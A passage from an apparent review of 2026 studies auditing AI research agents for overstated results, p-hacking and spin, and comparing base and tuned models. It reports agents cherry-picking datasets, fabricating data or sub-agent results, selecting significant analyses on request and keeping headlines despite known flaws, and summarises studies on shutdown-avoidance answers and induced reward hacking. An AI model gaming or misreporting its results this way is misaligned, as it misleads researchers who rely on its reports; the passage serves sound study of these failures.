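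This can turn a null result into a positive one without a single false sentence. Suppose a system tries five versions of a method, all with a true accuracy of 70%, on a test set of 500 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2.0 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 72.4% on average, and the best of twenty about 73.8%. The paper would report a gain of two to four points even though no version is better than any other. With the 10,000 test examples that Luo and colleagues used, the best of five would gain only about half a point. This is specification search, done by software that can try far more versions than a person would. An obvious cause is that the pipeline let the scoring step see the test results.

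Other tests gave less reason to suspect a preference for positive results. The researchers offered the systems two equally valid accuracy measures and corrupted the test labels so that one measure looked worse. They found no evidence that either system deliberately reported only the better-looking measure, though the choice sometimes depended on which measure the instructions listed first. Agent Laboratory's choice of datasets also seemed careless rather than optimistic. When it had to pick four out of 20, it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

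The AI Scientist v2 seemed more likely to cherry-pick datasets. When the list showed the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the list left out those scores. Both systems also sometimes used a subset of the data or made up a dataset without mentioning it in the paper.

Readers who saw only the papers would have missed most of these problems. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them, and it was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

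### Agents that gave up their best claims

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found agents that moved in the opposite direction. The team took research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was whether adjusting a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model for tabular data loses accuracy because the data have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results.

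Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, for reasons other than cherry-picking. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to support a more compelling conclusion. Both agents began with more marketable claims but switched to reporting negative results as the evidence came in.

In the personality project, the agent planned to report that trained traits carry over to behaviour it had not trained, but it dropped the claim after an early test found no such transfer. It later gave a rival method the same training budget. The result contradicted the paper's new main claim, and the agent acknowledged this in the final version. It used its remaining time on a nine-hour test of another method and recorded that the method failed. Sub-agents, to which the main agents delegated work, invented or misrepresented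 results five times. The main agents had instructions to check the sub-agents' work, and none of the five errors reached a final draft.

The agents behaved better than most collaborators had expected. Before the runs, seven of the 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would report results selectively or search for significant ones, and four predicted that it would misreport an experiment.

The agents concluded too much from their null results. In the tabular-data project, the agent tried six approaches, mostly on data it had artificially altered, and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It then argued that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", though Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work. In the same review, Nguyen praised the agent's paper for its honesty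 and its thorough list of limitations.

Six failures are weak evidence that the approaches don't work. Suppose all six did work, but each experiment was so small that it had only a 25% chance of detecting this. All six would still come out null about 18% of the time (0.75⁶). The experiments' actual statistical power is unknown, so the 25% is only an illustration, but the reviewers' main complaint was that the experiments were too narrow to support the conclusions.

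The project's final self-review included the same objection, that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", but the headline stayed the same. Many of the runs that Fei and colleagues audited also kept their headlines despite a correct criticism, though in this project the headline was negative.

Convenience may also partly explain this restraint. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not report that they were unable to answer the question. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this may have pushed the tabular-data agent towards a negative-results paper. Some of their collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was similar to gaming the task. The agents also used some positive framing. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts while the others were much more critical, and both agents cited the lenient verdict in their final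 reports.

GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the tabular-data project in OpenAI's Codex software. It registered its hypotheses in advance, and its project also ended in a negative finding, so the behaviour is not limited to one developer's model. But the evidence covers only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

### Why the audits disagree

The studies differ in almost everything that could matter.

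| Study | Models | Scaffold (the software around the model) | Instructions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trehan and Chopra | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | Six agents in sequence, plus Claude Code | Develop an idea into a conference paper | The researchers' own observations |
| Luo and colleagues | Mostly each system's default models | Agent Laboratory, The AI Scientist v2 | Solve an invented classification task | Controlled comparisons and logs |
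| Fei and colleagues | Eight, including Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI, four hours | Follow six stages, ending in a self-review | Claude Opus 5 with a list of faults |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenClaw or Codex, up to six days | Write a conference-quality paper, with repeated AI reviews | Original authors, plus log analysis |

Greater honesty in newer models could explain the contrast between Trehan and Chopra's results and those of Kirgis and colleagues, but not why Fei and colleagues, who also audited Claude Opus 4.8, reached the opposite verdict. Luck is not a good explanation either. If the model overclaimed in 86% of projects regardless of the conditions or the judge, two clean papers in a row would occur only about 2% of the time (0.14²).

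Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each group counted. Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented results. The heating-and-cooling report might have passed that test, since it overstated its comparison but disclosed a few pages later that the comparison was broken. The judge in the larger study could well have faulted the tabular-data paper, because that judge's list of faults included conclusions that the method does not support, which it found in 80 of Claude Opus 4.8's 100 runs. Giving both sets of papers to both judges would show how much of the disagreement comes from the different definitions.

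Definitions do not explain why some agents led with a success and others with a failure, but time and criticism might. The agents with four hours recorded a conclusion early and reviewed it once. Those with six days repeatedly revised their papers in response to AI reviewers, narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The reviewer built into their own scaffold never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. A critical reviewer may therefore push papers towards caution. But both six-day agents had turned to negative findings before their first review arrived, so criticism can only account for the later narrowing. Having days to run a second and third experiment may have mattered more.

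The instructions are a less likely cause of spin, since Fei and colleagues asked agents to say in advance what result would prove their hypothesis wrong, to weigh another explanation and to list limitations. Experiments that vary only the instructions are better evidence of their effect than any comparison between audits.

Fei and colleagues argue that the models, not the scaffold, cause the problems, because the same problems appeared in all eight model-scaffold combinations. Their design cannot separate the effects of model and scaffold, because each model ran in only one scaffold and six of the eight ran in Claude Code. All eight also shared the tasks, the time limit and the judge, any of which could have caused the same problems to appear.

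### Why audits can't identify the cause

An audit can show that an agent's report is too favourable by comparing it with what happened, but this comparison doesn't show why. The agent may have imitated the literature, learned to please graders, or never opened the log file, and any of these could produce the same sentence.

Plain error is common enough to consider as an explanation. In one run, MiniMax M3 made a tenfold mistake in its units, which made one kind of battery wear seem impossible to detect. The agent reported this result, which contradicted a published study, as "a critical finding". The mistake can explain that report without publication bias or reward training.

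Random misreadings can look like optimism. Imagine 100 projects, of which 80 produce null results and 20 positive ones, and an agent that misreads one in four at random. It will report 20 null results as positive and 5 positive results as null. An auditor would see four times as many optimistic errors as pessimistic ones, although the agent has no preference for either. To detect a real bias, the auditor must compare the share of null results that the agent reports as positive with the share of positive results that it reports as null. The published counts of overclaiming don't provide either share.

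Runs in which an agent wrote down the flaw and still kept the headline claim are more informative, because the agent knew about the flaw. But both accounts predict such runs. A model could have learned this behavior by imitating published papers, which often combine a confident abstract with a frank limitations section, or from training with a grader that mainly rewarded the headline claim.

None of these studies had researchers do the same projects under the same time limit and judge, so there is also no human baseline. Khan and colleagues found spin in 57% of abstracts for heart trials that missed their primary outcome, but they applied a different standard to a different kind of paper, so we can't tell whether 78% is worse. If human papers scored about the same under the judge that Fei and colleagues used, the agents might just be imitating their models' training text. A much higher rate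 for agents would suggest that something had amplified the habit, but post-training, the scaffold and the four-hour limit would all be possible causes.

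## How much does the wording of a request change what agents report?

Researchers can learn more about why agents overstate results by changing the request while keeping the data the same. An agent with a fixed habit learned from the literature should overstate results even when nobody asks for good news, whereas the overstatement of an agent trying to please the user should vary with the request. These causes are hard to separate in practice, partly because few requests are neutral.

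### An instruction to find support

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used a question from an earlier project in which 73 research teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams all had the same international survey data, yet their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

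Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, did the same task. In each run the agent wrote a plan, did the analysis and chose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support or not testable. Each agent did 20 runs with a standard request. In another 20, the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who "believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies". In a third set, the instructions were to explore alternative defensible analyses and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

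| Request | Claude Code: verdicts of support | Codex: verdicts of support |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Agent given a belief in the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Agent told to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Chance could easily explain every change in the table except Claude Code's jump from 10% to 90%, which is far too large.

The agent's estimates changed much less than its verdicts. With the standard request, an average of 18.7% of the estimates in a run were significantly negative, the direction the hypothesis predicts. The average was 26.0% when the agent was instructed to select supporting results, and the confidence intervals overlapped. A standard run already produced 53 estimates on average, usually including several that someone looking for support could cite, so the agent hardly needed new ones.

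Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias entered through interpretation, not estimation. This is probably right for most of the change, though 20 runs are too few to rule out a modest shift in the estimates as well. Their reading of Codex is less convincing. Its share of significantly positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, which they take as a sign that the instruction did not steer its analyses. But these estimates contradict the hypothesis, so the fall, if it was more than chance, went in the requested direction.

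### What happened to the decision rule

A decision rule states in advance which results will count as support, which leaves little to argue about afterward. For example, one rule in Claude Code's plans required significant negative effects on at least four of the six survey questions.

| Claude Code | Standard request | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an explicit rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
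| Conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Verdicts of support in runs without a rule | 2 of 9 | at least 10 of 12 |

Alizadeh and colleagues found only three runs in which the agent openly loosened a criterion. In one, the agent accepted a p-value of 0.10. In another, it decided after seeing the results that 16 of 18 estimates in the expected direction counted as support. The 18 estimates came from the same surveys, so they are much weaker evidence than 18 separate studies would be. Because such runs were rare, the researchers attribute the change mainly to plans that left out a rule, which let the agent decide later what its results meant.

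Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because only three fewer plans had a rule while 16 more runs ended in support. The published counts also imply that at least six of the eight runs with a rule ended in support, compared with none of the 11 under the standard request. Some of those rules may have been easier to meet, since the strict kind that counts significant questions appeared in only two plans, down from six. But only two conclusions quoted a rule, so Claude Code seems to have written several rules and then ignored them.

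### Was the standard request neutral?

With the standard request, the agents judged the hypothesis supported about as rarely as the human teams had. This counts against a strong default towards positive results, because an agent with that default could have chosen from many favourable estimates and had wide freedom in how to summarise them.

The request pointed towards a null result. It told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect and asked them to test whether that finding was robust. It also told them not to tune their results and to finish the plan before running any analysis. These instructions could have suppressed a habit of positive framing that would appear with a less careful request.

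The models may also have learned the answer in training. David Brady and Ryan Finnigan published the earlier study in 2014, and the project with 73 teams attracted a good deal of attention, so both were probably in the training text. The agents had instructions not to consult published results, but a model could still draw on what it had learned in training. Imitating the literature on this question would be enough to produce a null result.

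Counting verdicts is also a crude way to measure framing, because an agent can select "lack of support" and still surround it with hopeful prose.

### A compelling finding where there is nothing to find

Agents can't rely on remembered answers when the data are simulated. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 randomised trials of a programme to help people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings and psychological distress, measured after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any outcome.

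The researchers told agents that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The agents could explore the data as they liked, and the materials named no main outcome. The researchers also asked them to explain their choice and discuss its exploratory nature.

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | Of these, opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Of these, opening said the finding fails |
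|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 35% | 54% |

Someone who picked one outcome in advance would find a significant effect in about 5 trials out of 100. Someone who looked at all 18 combinations of outcome and follow-up would find at least one significant effect in about 60 of the 100 trials (1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60), if the outcomes were independent. Subgroups offer many more chances. The agents mentioned a median of 90 to 378 tests in their reports, depending on the model, so it isn't surprising that they usually had something significant to lead with.

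The tests were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues applied GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses to fresh data with no effects, the results were significant 4.1–5.9% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The excess false findings came from the agent's choice of which analysis to report. GPT-6-Luna also reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets based on three published studies, after the researchers had shuffled the treatment labels or added an imaginary treatment.

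These figures overstate how often the agents misled their readers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with a significant result in 74 reports, but about two-thirds of these said in their opening lines that the finding did not hold up, for example after a correction for the number of tests. A closer measure of positive-result framing is the share of all reports that led with a significant result and gave no concrete reason in the opening to doubt it. That share was roughly 83% for GPT-6-Luna, 62% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 23% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 19% for Claude Opus 5.5.

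Even 19% is a lot when every significant finding is false. But no version of the simulation used a plain request, such as to report what the programme achieved, so we can't tell how much of this behaviour the word "compelling" caused.

### Measuring how far the results drive the choice

On real data nobody knows whether a finding is false, so researchers need another way to detect selection. Gunsilius and colleagues use a quantity called the selection multiplier:

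λ = P(agent reports this analysis | its p-value is this small or smaller) / P(agent reports this analysis).

Suppose the sleep app from the earlier example does nothing, and 1,000 teams repeat the trial with an agent to write it up. Morning alertness will be significant by chance in about 50 of the trials. Say the agent makes alertness the headline in 40 of those 50, but in only 160 of the other 950. Alertness is then the headline in 80% of the significant trials and 20% of all trials, so the multiplier is 80/20 = 4. Of the 200 reports with alertness as the headline, 40 have a significant result. That is 20%, or four times the 5% a reader would expect from a useless app.

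If the agent's choice of analysis did not depend on the results, the multiplier on the false positive rate would be 1. A mild preference for low p-values can nearly double that rate. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks an analysis with a probability of one minus its p-value. The multiplier at the 5% level is then 1.95, so a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 9.75% of the time.

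To estimate the multiplier from one real dataset, the researchers draw many smaller random samples from it and run the agent's original analysis on each. They then start the agent from scratch on two groups of samples, those where that analysis looks at least as good as it did originally and those where it looks worse, and count how often the agent chooses the same analysis again in each group. They also use the multiplier to correct the agent's p-values.

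They did this with two well-known datasets. For the survey data on immigration and social policy, they asked for the "most compelling finding" for a policy brief. The other dataset came from a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania to see how a higher minimum wage affected employment. Here the request was for the "most statistically compelling finding" among analyses the agent could justify.

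| Data | Agent | Chose the same analysis when it looked as good or better | Chose it when it looked worse | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | GPT-6-Luna | 15.8% | 6.4% | 2.42 |
| Minimum wage | GPT-6-Luna | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 |
| Minimum wage | GPT-6.1-Terra | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 |
| Minimum wage | GPT-6.1-Sol | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 |
| Minimum wage | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 |

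These multipliers are much smaller than those on the simulated trials, where GPT-6-Luna's median was about 19 in the cases that allowed an estimate. The agents' logs for the immigration data show how selection can occur. GPT-6-Luna first limited itself to six welfare questions and described its later regressions as a check on breadth, not a hunt for results. It then led with unemployment support because that had "the clearest negative estimate".

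On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna chose how to measure employment partly by sensible defaults and partly by statistical significance. It chose each of the four main measures at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result. But it still chose one of them, full-time-equivalent staff excluding managers, 39% of the time when another measure would have given a more significant result.

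### Blunt requests and polite ones

Claude Sonnet 5.5 didn't select on the minimum-wage data because it turned down that part of the request. It declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result in 97% of its repeat runs. In the original run it explained that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Claude also named Card and Krueger in 18.7% of its sessions, so it may have remembered a respectable way to analyse the data. But when the researchers disguised the dataset, the multiplier was still only 1.01 and Claude refused just as often. (It named the study in 10.6% of those sessions, so the disguise was imperfect.)

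The same model led with a significant result in 74 of 100 trials of a useless programme. The data differed, so the wording may not explain the contrast. Still, "most statistically compelling" comes close to describing the statistical misconduct outright, while "one compelling, defensible finding" sounds like a reasonable request from a colleague.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a working paper covering 640 sessions with four published papers and eight prompts. The agents resisted open pressure to produce a significant result, but they searched across specifications when a prompt presented this as responsible reporting of uncertainty and asked for the upper bound of plausible estimates. Good researchers try several analyses to see how much an answer depends on them, so a model has reason to treat the second request as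 legitimate.

Claude Code's 18 verdicts of support don't fit this pattern perfectly, because the instruction to select matching results was fairly blunt. The instruction did describe the alternative analyses as "defensible", which may have helped. Claude Opus 4.7 is also an older model than Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Do agents tell people what they hope to hear?

A user may ask for a striking result or indicate that they hope for a particular answer. A sycophantic agent should respond to both, but so far there is only weak evidence that current agents respond to such hopes when analyzing data.

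In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, assigning agents a belief moved their average estimate by only 0.001 standard deviations, from −0.008 to −0.007. Among the human teams, those with the least favourable views of immigration averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for teams with neutral views. But the prompt gave the belief to the agent and included nothing about the report's reader, so the experiment tested role-playing more than flattery.

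Role-playing of this kind seems to have affected earlier models more. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents pro- and anti-immigration roles and found that the agents' results followed their roles. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated this with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant harm to welfare support and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant benefit. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its role.

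Gunsilius and colleagues came closer to testing flattery with their policy brief. In one version, the request came from a team working with groups that favour more open immigration and are tired of hearing that it erodes support for welfare. In another, the team worked with groups that want lower immigration and make that argument. The rest of the request was the same. In 13 of 20 runs for the first team, GPT-6-Luna led with an unwelcome analysis, in which more immigration went with less support for the unemployed. It led with the same analysis in 11 of 20 runs for the second team, which would have welcomed it.

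GPT-6-Luna reported a strong finding to both teams and didn't change the finding's direction to suit either one. The data may have limited its options, because all six estimates in its original run were negative. Even so, an agent tailoring its report to the first team could have led with the weakest estimate and called the evidence unclear.

### Would an imitator also respond to the request?

The corpus-imitation account can explain why Claude Code's verdicts change with the wording of a request. A habit copied from the literature need not be the same for every request, because a model that imitates text also imitates how text changes with its context, which includes the request. Published authors seldom call a null result compelling, so a request for a compelling finding makes a significant result more probable as the continuation. A request to check whether an earlier null is robust resembles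 the start of a replication report, where another null would be unremarkable.

The corpus-imitation account also predicts that wording will matter when it changes the kind of document the model is continuing. Wording that changes only what the reader hopes for is a better test of imitation against flattery. The two policy briefs were the same kind of document for readers with opposite hopes, and their similar findings fit imitation better than flattery. The findings also fit a version of the reward account in which training rewards agents for doing the task as described, since both requests asked for a compelling finding and both teams got one.

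Differences between agents are harder to explain by imitation alone. Claude Code and Codex received the same instruction to select supporting results, but one gave 18 verdicts of support and the other gave 5. On the minimum-wage data, three GPT models selected for significance and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not. Later training is again a likely source, although the software around each model could also contribute. For example, with the standard request, Codex ran about a third as many analyses per run as Claude Code, so it had fewer results to choose from.

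Claude's refusals also suggest that later training can work against selective reporting. GPT-6.1-Sol did not refuse in any of its repeat runs, even though the GPT models presumably also had access to the many papers that criticise picking the smallest p-value, from which a model could have learned to object.

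## Is the optimistic tilt present before post-training?

The agents in those experiments had all finished post-training, so their behaviour could have come from either pretraining or post-training. A more direct test uses open models released in two versions, one from before post-training (the base model) and one from after. Both learned from the same pretraining text, but only the later one has had reward training. If the base model already judges research too favourably, rewards can't have created that tendency. The difference between the two versions shows how much post-training added or removed.

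Two groups made this comparison in 2026, and their results disagree.

### A pair that hardly differed

Ho and colleagues built a benchmark that asks models to tell sound research proposals from weak ones. They tested both versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Version | Standard prompt: weak rejected | Standard prompt: sound approved | Strict prompt: weak rejected | Strict prompt: sound approved |
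|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 19.0% | 92.5% | 98.7% | 3.4% |
| Tuned | 19.2% | 92.8% | 89.3% | 17.2% |

With the standard prompt, the totals differ by one weak proposal out of 458 and two sound ones out of 641. Ho and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning is unlikely to be the only cause of the leniency. They say the result is consistent with the leniency originating earlier in training, and suggest that it may have to be fixed during or before pretraining.

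The results with the strict prompt complicate this reading. The base model approved 81% of the weak proposals with the standard prompt and about 1% with the strict one. A model with a firm expectation that research is sound would be unlikely to shift that much. The base model may instead have been poor at distinguishing weak proposals from sound ones and taken its default answer from the prompt. Its approval rates for sound and weak proposals differed by 11.5 percentage points with the standard prompt and 2 with the strict one, compared with 12 and 6.5 points for the tuned model.

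Ho and colleagues also compared Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. Under the standard prompt, the share of weak proposals rejected fell from 31% for the smallest model (2 billion parameters) to 19% for the 35-billion-parameter model. This resembles the TruthfulQA result, in which larger models imitated more misconceptions. But the 35-billion-parameter model also approved 93% of the sound proposals, up from 72% for the smallest, so it was both more lenient and better at distinguishing sound proposals from weak ones. The rejection rate did not keep falling with size, as the 122-billion-parameter model rejected 27% of the weak proposals.

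### Eleven pairs that moved in different directions

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked models about 60 everyday situations, such as whether a clothing shop's new online channel would become profitable. They asked about each situation twice, once for the probability of success and once for the probability of failure, and combined the two answers into a score:

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

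One scenario described a student who had attended most classes but felt unsure about some topics. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing the exam and, when asked separately, a 20% chance of failing. A 20% chance of failing implies an 80% chance of passing, so the skew is 72 − 80 = −8. Cho and Koshiyama count a negative skew as pessimistic and a positive one as optimistic. GPT-5.4's average skew over all 60 scenarios was +10.

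They then scored eleven base models and their tuned versions.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
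| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the score of all five Qwen models and raised the score of all four of Meta's Llama models. Cho and Koshiyama suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that Qwen's rewards gave more weight to truthfulness and Llama's to helpfulness. Models in one family share much of their training recipe, so the five Qwen pairs provide less evidence than five independent tests would.

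Six base models scored above zero and five scored below. If pretraining text tilted every model toward optimism, we would expect all of them to score on the same side of zero.

### What the skew score measures

Rearranging the formula shows a serious problem with the score:

skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

The skew score measures whether a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more or less than 100%, so swapping the two answers doesn't change it. If GPT-5.4 had given the student a 20% chance of passing and a 72% chance of failing, the score would still have been −8. A forecaster who gave every venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score zero, and so would one who gave the opposite answers. A positive score may only mean that the model gives high probabilities to whatever outcome the question mentions.

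The separate averages that Cho and Koshiyama report for six tuned models, from a smaller run, suggest that this often happens. GPT-5.4 gave success an average probability of 54.2% and failure 55.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated failure as more likely than success on average, yet all three models have positive skews and count as optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge the problem for GPT-5.4-mini, attributing its score to "joint inflation" of both answers, but they still include it in the 14 of 16 models they list as optimistic.

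The same problem affects their debiasing test. They warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, and they conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias. But they compare the change in the mean with a skew of +10, which is a different quantity. A perfect correction might lower every estimate of success by five points and raise every estimate of failure by five. With equal numbers of each, this would remove the skew but leave the mean unchanged.

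OptimismBench therefore gives good evidence that post-training can change how a model answers paired questions, and that the change differs between developers. It doesn't show that Llama's post-training made the models more hopeful, or that Qwen's made them less so.

### Other reasons the two tests might disagree

Judging whether an experiment can test a hypothesis is a different task from guessing whether someone will keep up an exercise routine. In a pilot by Cho and Koshiyama, even small changes to the task reversed the sign of the score. Llama 3.3 70B scored +13 when estimating probabilities and −70 when rating how strongly it would recommend a course of action. Ho and colleagues also tested only one pair, from a newer Qwen generation than any in OptimismBench. When families differ this much, a single pair could easily be unrepresentative.

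Base models are awkward to test because they may not answer the question. The two Llama-3.1 base models gave usable answers only 58–63% of the time, and Mistral's base model did so 11% of the time. Ho and colleagues don't report the share of usable answers for their base model, although their prompt required a step-by-step justification in a strict format.

Worked examples in the prompt help base models produce usable answers, but they can also influence the content of those answers. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had models list four properties they associated with a word, and more than half of the base models' outputs were unusable until the prompt included extra examples. Drawing the examples from one category shifted the base models' answers towards that category by 6–8 percentage points, about twice the shift in the tuned models' answers. A base model prompted with two soberly written null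 results would presumably write a third in the same style.

One way around this is to compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers instead of having it write. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) did this for the base models in *Instructed to Bias*. Researchers could likewise give a base model a set of trial results and compare its probabilities for "an encouraging trend towards longer sleep" and "no detectable difference in sleep".

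The word "base" can also be misleading, because developers often finish pretraining with a stage of selected material, sometimes called midtraining, that may include questions with answers or text written by other models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their base models on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach them the format of the tests. If Qwen3.5's base model had similar training, its close match with the tuned version would be less surprising, and some of its leniency could have come from the post-training of any models that wrote its training text.

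### Neither test looks at writing

How optimistically a model judges proposals or forecasts results could differ from how positively it describes a null result or a failed trial. The closest comparison of base and tuned models as scientific writers concerns vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave both versions of Llama 3.2-3B the first halves of 9,853 medical and biological abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of these more often than the human authors had. "Underscore" rose from about 4 uses per million words to 125.

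To test whether human feedback could be the cause, Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of these words they contained. In 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. Reward training can amplify even a slight preference like this one, as the formula given earlier shows. The experiment doesn't prove that this happened in Llama, since Llama's post-training also changed other things.

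*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside scientific writing, where base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people's responses in psychology experiments better than their post-trained versions did. Post-training thus seems to move models away from what people would write or choose. If human authors spin half of their failed trials, that shift could make a model's reports more honest or less honest. Counting words can't show which, but Juzek and Ward's method could if someone applied it to trials that missed their primary outcomes and graded the conclusions for spin.

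### A habit that appears only after tuning

Even if such a test found no spin in a base model and plenty in its tuned version, research on cognitive biases suggests caution in treating the result as clear support for the reward account.

In 2023, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues found that tuned models showed stronger biases than base models. One was belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true. On a scale from −1 to 1, one measure of this bias rose from 0.01 in the base Mistral 7B to 0.26 in the tuned version. The tuning may have caused the increase.

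Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled one another more than models with the same instruction data. They conclude that latent bias originates in pretraining and that tuning affects how it shows.

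The grouping was loose, scoring 0.10 for pretraining and 0.03 for instruction data on a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, and the tuning included no reinforcement learning. Still, comparing base and tuned models can show when a habit appears but not where it came from, because a base model that barely follows the question may not show a habit it learned in pretraining until tuning reveals it.

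### Experiments that change the pretraining text

Researchers can test more directly whether the tilt precedes post-training by pretraining models on different text and then giving them identical post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky dismissed this design as "costly and unrealistic", but Tice and colleagues have since carried out a version of it.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary text only. For two others, they added invented documents that made up roughly 1% of the training data. The documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model, and badly for the other. The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible answers, one of which a misbehaving AI would choose, such as avoiding being shut down.

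Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad answer 45% of the time, the model trained on extra bad examples 51%, and the model trained on extra good examples 9%. All three then had the same instruction tuning and the same training on pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad answer 34% of the time and the model trained on extra good examples 9%.

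Unexpectedly, the model trained on the bad examples started out worse than the ordinary one but ended up better after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier to train away. If that also applied to science, spin might be easier to remove from a model trained on a lot of it, and the state of the literature would be a poor guide to how the finished model behaves.

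In preliminary work at Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a behaviour closer to spin. They continued the pretraining of several models on invented documents that claimed either that Claude often games its instructions for reward or that it never does. One test task asked for a persuasive review of a phone, and the model failed if it exaggerated the features or played down reported faults. In a small Claude model, the overall failure rate on such tasks was 4.1% without this training, 7.2% after training on the first set of documents and 2.9% after training on the second.

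Realistic post-training, which in some versions included reinforcement learning, made these differences much smaller and removed some of them. But the documents could have a delayed effect. When the researchers later trained some tuned models in a setting that rewarded cheating, those that had been trained on documents about a cheating Claude became much more reward-seeking than the others. Text and rewards may therefore reinforce each other, even when the text no longer seems to have an effect.

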